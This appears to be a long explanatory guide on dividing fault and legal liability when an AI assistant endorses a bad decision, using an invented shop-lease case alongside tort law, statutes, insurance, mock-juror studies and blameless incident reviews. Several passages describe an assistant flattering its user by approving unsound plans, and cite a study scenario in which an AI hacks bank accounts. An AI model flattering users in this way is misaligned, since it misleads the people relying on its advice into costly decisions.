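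Under the simplest test of causation, an adviser caused the loss only if the owner would not have signed without that adviser's approval. If two advisers approved and the owner would have stopped only if both had objected, neither counts as a cause, although together they could have prevented the loss. Giving each adviser a score of 1/2 is more sensible. Courts also make an exception to the test when, for example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either fire alone would have destroyed.

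The scores are not shares of the loss, because they can add up to more than 1. When two objections were needed, the advisers score 1/2 each and the owner's signature scores 1, for a total of 2. Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) stresses that the measure does not behave like a probability, even though it runs from 0 to 1.

Timing also affects the score. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Suzy scores 1/2, because the breaking would have depended on her throw only if Billy had not thrown. Billy scores 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Similarly, an endorsement that the owner received after signing would score 0.

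The result also depends on how an investigator describes the case. Suppose the owner asked three assistants, all built on one laboratory's model, and would have stopped only if all three had objected. Each "yes" scores 1/3. But if better training would have made all three object, the laboratory's training scores 1. An investigator who counted only the separate answers would understate the laboratory's contribution.

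Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which accounts for what a party knew. It is the party's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely each one was. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of the ten knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Because courts often care about what a party should have known, they suggest that an investigator could use that instead of what the party actually knew.

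The same method gives the software firm's blame for an undeserved "yes". In the earlier invented figures, 85 of every 100 owners sign after an endorsement and 40 would sign after a clear warning, so a warning alone would have stopped 45. Suppose half of the remaining 40 would have stopped if their accountants had also objected. The assistant's answer then scores 1 for 45 owners, 1/2 for 20 and 0 for the other 35, an average of 0.55. The attributable fraction gives no weight to the 20 owners who needed a second objection.

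Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their measure, so it can show that a party's contribution mattered but not that the party was at fault. Their example is President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths from the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, one must also consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. The measure therefore gives the same score to an honest "yes" and a flattering one, and to an accountant who read the lease and one who did not.

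### How courts turn fault into money

Courts divide liability by percentages of fault, a process called *apportionment*. The American *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two considerations for setting these percentages: the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware the party was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm.

Suppose the owner's claims against both companies survive the defences described earlier. The laboratory knew that its model approved most unsound plans and did not tell the firm. The firm sold the assistant as a business adviser after very little testing. The owner gave honest figures but skipped the $500 review. A jury might put 50% of the fault on the laboratory, 20% on the firm and 30% on the owner. No formula produces these numbers, and another jury could easily differ by ten points.

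The effect of the owner's 30% share depends on where she sues. California and New York use *pure comparative fault*, under which a court reduces her damages by her own percentage, however high it is. Most American states use *modified comparative fault*, under which she recovers nothing if her share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state. A few places, including Maryland and Virginia, keep the older rule of *contributory negligence*, under which any fault of her own normally defeats a negligence claim.

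Other rules determine how much she can collect from each company. Under *several liability*, each company pays only its own percentage. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect everything she is owed from either company, which can then ask the other to contribute.

| Rule | Owner's fault | What she recovers of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, several liability | 30% | $140,000: $40,000 from the firm and $100,000 from the laboratory |
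| Pure comparative fault, joint and several liability | 30% | $140,000, all of it from either company if she chooses |
| Modified comparative fault, 50% bar | 49% | $102,000 |
| Modified comparative fault, 50% bar | 50% | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence | 1% | Nothing |

In a state with a 50% bar, one percentage point of fault is normally worth $2,000 to her, but the point between 49% and 50% is worth $102,000. Juries can't measure fault that finely, so an investigator should give a range. "Between 20% and 40%" supports an award under either kind of comparative fault. "Between 40% and 55%" could mean up to $120,000 or nothing under a 50% bar, which gives the parties a strong reason to settle.

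Joint and several liability matters most when one company can't pay. If the laboratory went bankrupt, the owner would get only $40,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the firm would have to pay the full $140,000, although it was only 20% at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a victim 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can collect $99,000 from a wealthy defendant who was also only 1% at fault. That seems harsh, but the alternative is to leave a bankrupt company's share with the victim. Some states compromise by making a defendant pay the others' shares only if it had most of the fault. Where the threshold is 51%, the laboratory would escape this rule because it was 50% at fault.

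If the loss is purely financial, the laboratory is quite likely not legally liable at all. States differ on whether a jury can assign fault to someone who is not a defendant. If the jury can, and liability is several, the owner gets $40,000 and bears the laboratory's share herself. If it can't, it has to divide 100% of the fault between her and the firm. Keeping the ratio of 30 to 20 would make her 60% at fault and the firm 40%. She would then recover $80,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing under a 50% bar.

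States with a threshold also differ on whose fault they compare with hers. Many compare her 30% with the defendants' combined 70%. Wisconsin compares her share with each defendant's separately, so she could recover $100,000 from the laboratory but nothing from the firm, whose share is smaller than hers. An investigator who recommends percentages should find out which rule applies before telling anyone what they are worth in damages.

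### Shares set by statute

*Senate Bill 26-189*, which the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026, requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in discrimination cases. The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. A tool materially influences a decision if its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

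Suppose a landlord screens applicants for flats with software that unlawfully rejects people because of their religion. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the landlord 60% at fault and the developer 40%, the landlord owes $60,000 and the developer $40,000. The new law makes neither liable for the other's share, although existing law might. If the developer had sold the software only for sorting maintenance requests, it would not be liable under this section for the landlord's use of it to choose tenants. A developer's promises and documentation therefore help determine its share.

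The law does not help the shop owner, because nobody discriminated against her, she made the decision herself, and the law covers only residential leases. It also excludes general chat tools if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. Still, a court dividing fault in the lease case could reasonably consider the same things, especially whether the firm used the model for a purpose the laboratory had advertised.

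Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. The attorney general's detailed rules were in draft at a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply and for a narrower presumption about when a tool materially influences a decision. That presumption could also matter in private lawsuits, because a developer is liable under the fault-sharing section only if its tool materially influenced the decision.

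California's Assembly Bill 316, effective 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

In a California court, the software firm could therefore argue that the laboratory had hidden a fault or that the owner had ignored her accountant. It could not avoid liability by arguing that the assistant had acted on its own. The law applies to users too, so a consultant who gave a client an assistant's bad advice could not use that defense either.

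The bill's practical effect may be modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of it, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no examples of defendants who had succeeded with such a defence, and cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an attempt. Business groups had feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence of other people's fault, but the final text expressly protects such evidence. Claimants must still prove every part of their case, so the bill would not help an owner who could not show that either company had been careless.

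### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can also agree in advance who will pay, for example through an *indemnity*, which is a promise to cover another party's losses and usually its legal costs. Nguyen and colleagues leave the split between a developer and a deployer mostly to contract law, because both are usually corporations that can negotiate over the risk. That assumption is realistic for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a small software firm may have to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

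Suppose the owner collects her $140,000 from the firm under joint and several liability. Without a contract, the firm could ask the laboratory for $100,000. If their contract limited the laboratory's liability to $10,000, the firm would bear $130,000 of a loss for which it was 20% at fault. If the firm had also promised to indemnify the laboratory, it would bear all $140,000. The contract only determines how the two companies divide the loss, and it does not limit what the owner can claim from the laboratory, because she is not a party to it.

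An investigator should therefore record fault and payment separately. The laboratory is still 50% at fault even if the firm has agreed to pay for everything. A developer that can pass on the whole cost of its mistakes has less reason to prevent them, which may be why Colorado restricts indemnities. Its law voids contract terms that protect a developer or deployer from paying for its own part in unlawful discrimination. The law makes an exception for a developer if the customer used the tool in a way the tool was not made or sold for and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately because of this change. Colorado's restriction does not apply to a claim about a bad lease.

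Indemnities offered by AI companies may not cover bad advice either. In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. That kind of promise would protect a software firm if the assistant copied a textbook on leases, but not if the assistant approved a lease that ruined the firm.

Insurance may fill the gap, depending on which policy the firm has. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, while professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions cover, usually covers claims over bad advice. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from both. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for several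 kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. In 2025, however, some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover for losses caused by faulty AI tools.

An AI exclusion in the firm's insurance policy can keep the owner from being paid, though it doesn't change anyone's share of the fault. If the firm also has few assets, she may recover very little of the $40,000 it owes her. An exclusion for any claim "arising from" AI could apply even if the main fault was a salesperson's promise that the assistant could replace an accountant. A deployer should arrange its insurance before it offers an assistant to customers, when it can still buy a different policy or stop the assistant from endorsing decisions this large.

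## Checking the shares against known errors in how people blame

The shares in the lease case (30% for the owner, 20% for the software firm and 50% for the laboratory) rest on somebody's judgment. Experiments have found consistent errors in such judgments. For instance, people assign some of the blame to the software itself, and they think less of a decision once they know it ended badly. An investigator can check a set of shares for these errors before anybody relies on it.

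### Where the assistant's share goes

In their mock-juror study of November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to each judge two of four invented incidents. The incidents were a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney trouble, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of a business's files. In every incident, the victim, the person using the AI, and the company that deployed it were different parties.

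The experiment had three phases. First, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, the jurors learned some of the rules that turn fault into money and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

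Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the study's checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. They did so in about 40% of judgments on the leaked manuscript and 37% on the deleted files, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and under 10% on the weight-loss plan. The company deploying the AI had helped cause the harm only in the first two stories, so some jurors may have blamed the AI as a stand-in for the company. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

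When the AI was no longer an option, jurors had to reassign its share of the blame. The researchers call it *blame leakage* when that share goes to the user or the victim, and they measure it in two ways. Three jurors who initially divided the blame in the manuscript case identically show how the two measures differ.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
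| Juror A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, as juror A decided, so jurors B and C both leaked blame. Under the proportional measure, the other parties should keep their original ratios, so each share is divided by the 85% that did not belong to the AI. The deployer's 40% becomes 47%, the user's 35% becomes 41% and the victim's 10% becomes 12%. Juror B's answer matches these figures, so only juror C leaked blame under this measure.

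Blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgments (73%) by the absolute measure and in 26 of 95 (27%) by the proportional one, which can't be applied to the two judgments that gave the AI all the fault. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how often people went wrong. The absolute measure treats a deployer like an employer who is responsible for everything an employee does, which is stricter than the law generally is for AI. The proportional measure follows what American courts usually do with the share of a defendant who can't pay. Some of the 27% may still be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group repeated the first task unchanged.

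Neither formula is a good guide for an investigator, though. If a juror blames an AI for repeating a confidential manuscript, spreading the AI's share proportionally gives part of it to the author, even though someone other than the author had the power to prevent the disclosure. It is better to write down what the assistant did wrong and then ask whose conduct explains it.

In the lease case, suppose the investigator first assigns 30% of the responsibility to the owner, 20% to the software firm, 30% to the laboratory and 20% to the assistant (all invented figures). If both companies can pay, the owner's compensation depends on what happens to the assistant's share.

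| Where the assistant's 20% goes | Owner's share | She recovers of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All to the laboratory | 30% | $140,000 |
| To everyone in proportion | 37.5% | $125,000 |
| All to the owner | 50% | $100,000, or nothing under a 50% bar |

If the assistant seemed at fault because it told the owner what she hoped to hear, its share belongs mainly to the laboratory that trained it that way. If it seemed at fault for not looking at her books, the software firm should take the share, because the firm decided what the assistant could see. If it was wrong only because she had hidden her falling sales, it should not have had a share.

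The owner may be more exposed to leakage than anyone in the experiment because she is both the user and the victim, so blame that leaks to either falls on her. But the jurors had no separate developer to blame, and might have assigned some of the leaked blame to one if they had.

As a remedy, the researchers suggest applying joint and several liability to companies and users who are careless with generative AI. A victim could then collect from the deployer the damages for blame that had leaked to a user with no money. This would not help in the 23 judgments where, by the absolute measure, blame leaked only to the victim, or restore anything the shop owner lost through leakage.

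### How far to trust the percentages

Nguyen and colleagues also found that people rank the parties' fault more reliably than they judge the size of each share. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When two parties had contributed unintentionally and one met more of the other conditions, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. An investigator can therefore defend the order of the shares with more confidence than their sizes, which is another reason to report ranges.

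Knowing the money at stake had a small effect. Among jurors who learned a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 judgments moved across it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only rules without one. One juror lowered the victim's share from 50%, which would have barred any compensation, to 49% and repeated the same reasons. Others who crossed a threshold offered a new argument about the facts. Their explanations did not mention the rule or the money at stake, so written reasons are a poor way to find out whether money influenced a percentage.

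### Whether following advice lightens blame

The owner's share also depends on how much credit she gets for having asked. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) measured this with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon offset scheme. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the two options. Then 633 other people, a representative American sample, could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish these choices. Each point spent took three points from the chooser.

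Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice that nobody had advised. They spent 4.34 when advice had encouraged the choice and 6.12 when advice had opposed it. Whether an AI or a person had written the advice made no difference. When the advice had encouraged the choice, the averages were 4.33 for AI and 4.35 for a person. However, when participants divided responsibility between chooser and adviser on a 100-point scale, they gave a human adviser about two points more than an AI. That difference was evidently too small to affect how much they spent on punishment.

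Following selfish advice thus reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which is hard to justify. The choosers already knew what each option paid, so the advice could not have misled them about the payoffs. At most, they could say that someone had talked them into it. The shop owner has a better excuse if she asked about something she could not judge herself, and an investigator should then reduce her blame more than that of a person who only wanted permission.

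*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an American experiment from March 2020. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

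A sample of 1,202 American adults gave an average score of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the scores for accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) were about equal. For both the standard and the unusual dose, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the choice than when it advised against it. American participants therefore gave the AI's support the same modest weight whether or not it agreed with normal practice. The 1,358 German adults gave it less weight, 0.30 points for the standard dose and 0.07 for the unusual one. A sample of 248 German doctors, who resemble the experts German courts appoint, also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it.

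Studies of how people blame radiologists have similar results. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, who saw a radiologist as more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Such judgments give professionals a reason to agree with an AI even when they doubt it.

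In a later experiment by the same team, mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, but 53% did so if the radiologist had read it twice. The second reading was evidence of care, even though it did not help the patient. An owner who paid for a lease review should likewise get credit for it, even if the reviewer missed the problem.

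Courtroom judges seem to get no such protection. Researchers gave Americans a story in which a judge puts a repeat drunk driver on probation, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation or prison. The 2,765 participants blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for overruling it. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. In a further sample of about 1,400 people, both differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Many participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected the duty to judge.

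*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports the opposite result. In stories about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, people held a human decision-maker less responsible for an apparently biased decision if an AI had contributed to it. Advice from a person reduced perceived responsibility by about as much.

An early study also found that people hold a driver less responsible for a crash when an AI was assisting. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. When the car crashed, participants rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower on a 200-point scale if the system had been active than if it had been inactive. They rated the AI's responsibility 47 points higher, although they also described it as a tool. A follow-up with 194 people used a warning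 device without AI, and the paper concludes that responsibility was no longer shared. But the driver's rating still fell by 17 points, so the contrast between AI and ordinary devices is less certain than the paper suggests.

These results do not support reducing someone's blame by a standard amount because they took advice. The results may vary because people forgive someone who asked for advice as part of being careful, but not an official whose job is to decide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the studies disagree even about courts. The two court studies may differ because one asked about bias and the other about a fatal mistake. The most consistent finding is that people treat someone who received advice similarly whether it came from an AI or a human. If an investigator would blame the owner much less for trusting an accountant who gave the same answer as the AI, there should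 be a specific reason, such as the accountant's qualifications.

### Who else appears in the story

People also judge a user differently depending on which other parties they hear about. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, began with a story in which a user tells an AI to make money and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 on average and the user's at 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's rating rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47.

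Another group read a version of the first story that added a developer, who had released the AI without testing whether it could attack banks. Participants judged this developer to be a major cause. They rated the user significantly lower than readers of the original story had, even though the user in this version had also left the AI unsupervised. The two groups rated the AI about the same.

Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

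Blame has no fixed total, and the developer's carelessness does not make the user more careful, so lowering the user's rating because of the developer looks like a mistake. The effect of splitting the AI into components is even harder to defend. The comparisons are weaker because the researchers recruited the groups for separate studies instead of randomly assigning people to the versions.

In the lease case, an investigator who has the owner's chat log but nothing from the laboratory is likely to blame her too much. Her lawyer could cause the opposite error by describing every company and component in the supply chain, which would make her look less careless.

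### How decision-makers see their own responsibility

A person's own sense of responsibility can also mislead. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose how to handle ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

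Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. A choice between two actions was enough to make people feel responsible, even though no participant could have prevented the final crash. So if the owner says after the closure that it was all her fault, that is weak evidence that she did anything wrong. An employee who could only approve what an assistant recommended may feel little responsibility, and in this case the feeling may be accurate.

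Some people seek advice partly to share responsibility for the outcome. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch gave 143 managers a deliberately poor sales forecast and let them correct it. Managers whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to justify themselves in writing. Some managers were excused from this if they left the adviser's figure unchanged, so they could let the adviser take the blame.

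When the adviser was a person, managers who could shift the blame changed the forecast by 2.8% on average, compared with 5.1% for managers who couldn't. The managers who could shift the blame also made slightly less accurate final forecasts. Being able to shift blame did not have this effect when the adviser was an AI. Managers who could do so changed the forecast by 6.0% on average, compared with 5.2% for those who couldn't. The evidence for this difference between human and AI advisers is weak, because only 23 managers had a human adviser they could blame.

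*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) reports a similar finding from 806 people considering medical and financial decisions. They thought human advisers bore more responsibility than algorithms, and this belief made them more likely to choose a human.

These studies suggest that people who want someone to blame would rather consult a human adviser, such as an accountant, than an algorithm, so an investigator should not assume that the shop owner consulted the assistant to have something to blame. But the algorithms in these studies were not conversational assistants like hers. In Aschauer and colleagues' study, managers who felt comfortable dealing with the AI were more willing to leave its bad forecast unchanged when they could blame it. A fluent assistant that discusses a plan at length may therefore make a better scapegoat than a program that produces a number.

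### Judging a decision by its outcome

In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias, five studies of how students judge other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation should relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The man recovers in one version and dies in another.

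Students rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died, although the risk was 8% in both versions and they knew everything relevant that the doctor had known. The same happened with gambles for money. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their own ratings. Telling an investigator to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough.

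Outcome bias can affect every party's share. After a shop closes, the owner's signature looks reckless, the assistant's "yes" looks foolish and the software firm's testing looks inadequate, even if all three would have seemed sensible had the shop done well. The experiments on judges and doctors can't show how large this effect is with AI advice, because every scenario they used ended in harm.

Longin and colleagues did vary the outcome, and they found a different pattern. Participants rated the active AI system 86 points more responsible on the 200-point scale when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed. The driver's rating was nearly the same either way. Participants rated who was responsible, not whether a decision was good, so this is not a replication of Baron and Hershey. But it suggests that an AI may get credit for successes more readily than blame for failures. A software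 firm could benefit by advertising the shops that prospered after its assistant approved them, while treating each closure as the owner's decision.

### What invented stories cannot show

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who read a short story and answered questions alone. The story stated who had known what, but the parties to a real dispute often disagree about that. Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another before they decide. Discussion might correct a juror who assigns the assistant's share of the blame to the victim, or it might lead the others to do the same.

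The stories also differ from the lease case. None involves a user who lost her own money after an assistant endorsed a plan she already favoured, and most describe advice that somebody received, not agreement they invited by how they asked. People might be harder on an owner who went looking for a "yes", or more sympathetic because the loss was hers.

An experiment can show that a detail changes how much people blame someone, but not whether it should. For example, reading a scan twice is a good reason for less blame, but the number of components in an AI system is not. An investigator therefore needs a moral or legal reason to call a difference in blame an error. Investigators can best use the experiments to decide where to look for errors, and should not use the average results to adjust a particular person's share.

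### Checks to make before settling the shares

1. **Judge the exchange before learning the outcome.** Someone who doesn't know that the shop closed should assess the question, the answer and the decision to sign. Hiding the outcome removes its influence by design, but none of the AI experiments described here tried it as a remedy.
2. **Give the assistant no share from the start.** Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when people have to take back blame they have already given to an AI, and not whether starting without it prevents leakage.
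3. **State how often the assistant is wrong.** This has been tested on mock jurors: AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that learning the AI's error rates made people less severe towards radiologists who had disagreed with it. The effect on someone who agreed with the AI may be different, especially if she never knew the figures.
4. **Swap the assistant for a human adviser.** If the owner's share changes although the answer and her knowledge stay the same, the investigator should be able to say why. Leib and colleagues found equal punishment after AI and human advice, but they did not test the swap as a way to correct anyone's judgment.
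5. **Describe all the parties in similar detail, then reassess the owner's conduct by itself.** Carro and Lagnado's results show that adding a developer can change how people see a user. They don't show which version of the story produces the fairer judgment.
6. **Settle the percentages before calculating the money.** Nguyen and colleagues found that showing people the financial consequences shifted a few judgments, which is a reason for this order. They did not compare it with a procedure in which jurors knew the consequences from the beginning.

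## Holding an incident review that does not look for a culprit

To keep its assistant from approving the next customer's bad lease, the software firm can hold a *blameless review*, in which the people involved look for causes and repairs and the firm does not punish anyone for reporting what they did. Finding the laboratory 50% at fault will not prevent another bad approval. The firm should not wait for an investigator or a court to divide the fault, because people soon forget what they knew and why they acted.

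### Learning without punishment

Governments have long investigated air crashes without looking for a culprit. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Under the 2001 edition, reproduced on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, a guide from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes the purpose in the same way. Courts and regulators can still assign blame in separate proceedings. The 2001 edition only recommended keeping those proceedings separate from the investigation, while ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) treats the separation as a requirement.

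The separation matters because investigators depend on people who were there, and those people will leave out their own mistakes if the truth could get them fired. *Engineering a Safety Culture*, by the psychologist James Reason (1997), describes two reporting schemes that dealt with this problem. In one, US pilots report their errors to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. The aviation regulator waives fines and licence suspensions for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

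British Airways promised its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they reported. The number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The increase is good evidence that crews trusted the promise, but the fall is weaker evidence that flying became safer, because James Reason, who reports these figures, offers no comparison with an airline that had no such scheme.

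In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, safety researcher Sidney Dekker recommends asking what was responsible for an accident before asking who was. He argues that people's mistakes follow from features of their tools and tasks, which an organisation can change. He would hold someone accountable for making each change and checking that it works, rather than for what happened in the past.

Software companies adopted these ideas to deal with system failures. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in a 2012 post, which he later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He warned of a cycle in which managers punish an engineer, other engineers stop telling them about problems, and the managers then know too little to prevent the next failure. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large computer systems, tells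 reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted correctly on the information they had. The chapter explains that "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes". Google reports fewer failures as a result, but it bases this on its own experience, not a controlled test.

### The review, step by step

Suppose the software firm reviews the lease case. The details below are invented.

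1. The reviewers build a timeline from logs, messages and people's accounts, starting well before the failure. Here it begins in January, when the firm moved to a new version of the model, and not in June, when the owner asked her question.
2. They write down what each person knew at each point, leaving out anything the person learned later. In March a support worker noticed that customers were asking about leases. The manager who wrote the assistant's standing instructions did not know this.
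3. They ask why each action made sense to the person at the time. The manager had told the assistant to be encouraging because customers had complained that it was cold.
4. They list the contributing conditions, meaning whatever made the failure more likely and would still be there if other people held the same jobs. The firm tested the assistant on invoices but not on leases, and reading customers' questions was nobody's job.
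5. They choose repairs, and give each one an owner, a deadline and a result that somebody can check.

Reviewers can easily skip the third step when someone accepts the blame. Etsy (2016) gives an example from its own reviews. An engineer called Phil released a change that caused a nine-minute outage. He apologised and said he had not been paying attention. His colleagues were ready to record the cause as engineer error, but the person leading the review asked him to go back over what he had done. Two colleagues had checked his change and told him it looked good. He had then waited for the automatic tests and read on the results page that none had failed. When he put the page on a large screen, most people in the room also saw a zero. The number was actually an eight, in a small slanted font that put slashes through its zeros. Changing the font would help every engineer who used the page,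 but telling Phil to pay attention would have left the next person to misread it.

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a later workbook chapter with the same title, describes a more damaging failure. Google was retiring a rack of machines, and part of the automatic process failed after it had wiped their disks. Staff ran the process again to find out why. This time the list of machines to wipe was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as placing no limit on what to wipe. Within minutes it had wiped all of Google's machines of that type worldwide. Rerunning a failed process is ordinary, so the useful question was why the software allowed it to do so much damage. Google spent several weeks adding checks, and it credits them with limiting a similar failure three years later to far fewer machines.

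The workbook also lists what makes a repair worthless. Nobody can carry out a proposal to "make humans less error-prone", for example, and other proposals use words like "improve" without defining what would count as an improvement. In the lease case, "make the assistant more careful" would fail in the same way. A better repair would have the head of testing try the assistant on 100 old leases by 1 October, and the firm switch off lease approvals if the assistant endorses more than 30% of the unsound ones.

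### Questions to ask about an endorsement

When an assistant endorsed the decision, reviewers can ask some further questions, the first being why the person asked the assistant at all. The shop owner may have asked because the landlord wanted an answer by Friday and her accountant was away until Monday. In that case, time pressure was a contributing condition, and the assistant could have suggested asking the landlord for three more days.

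Reviewers also need to find out what the assistant's agreement replaced. For the owner, that may have been a call to her accountant. Inside a company, an assistant sometimes takes over a check that a person used to make, and the company may have forgotten what else that person noticed. Human approval can be just as empty, though, since two colleagues approved Phil's change and neither prevented the outage.

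Reviewers can also ask who would have objected and why they had no chance to. The accountant might have pointed out the three falling quarters, and so might a bank if the owner had needed a loan. The firm could then have the assistant show customers their own recent sales before it discusses any long commitment. That would help even if the model stayed as agreeable as before.

The firm should hold some of these reviews after decisions that turned out well. According to a note in Annex 13, an accident differs from a serious incident only in its result. If the assistant approved an unsound lease that happened to make money, the failure is the same as with the owner's lease, and reviewing it avoids outcome bias.

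### The substitution test and the limits of leniency

Reason thought a "no-blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable, because a few acts, such as sabotage, drug use and reckless rule-breaking, deserve punishment, and colleagues would think it unjust to excuse them. He proposed a *just culture*, in which people can safely report mistakes and also know where the organisation draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

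His *substitution test* helps draw that line. In the version used by Vietnam Airlines, the person's peers decide whether someone equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person is probably blameless. If not, the reviewers look for causes such as poor training before they consider negligence. A similar test in a guide from EPUT, an NHS trust in Essex, also covers whether the person missed training that their peers received and whether senior staff failed to supervise them. If any of these is true, the trust considers singling that person out unlikely to be appropriate.

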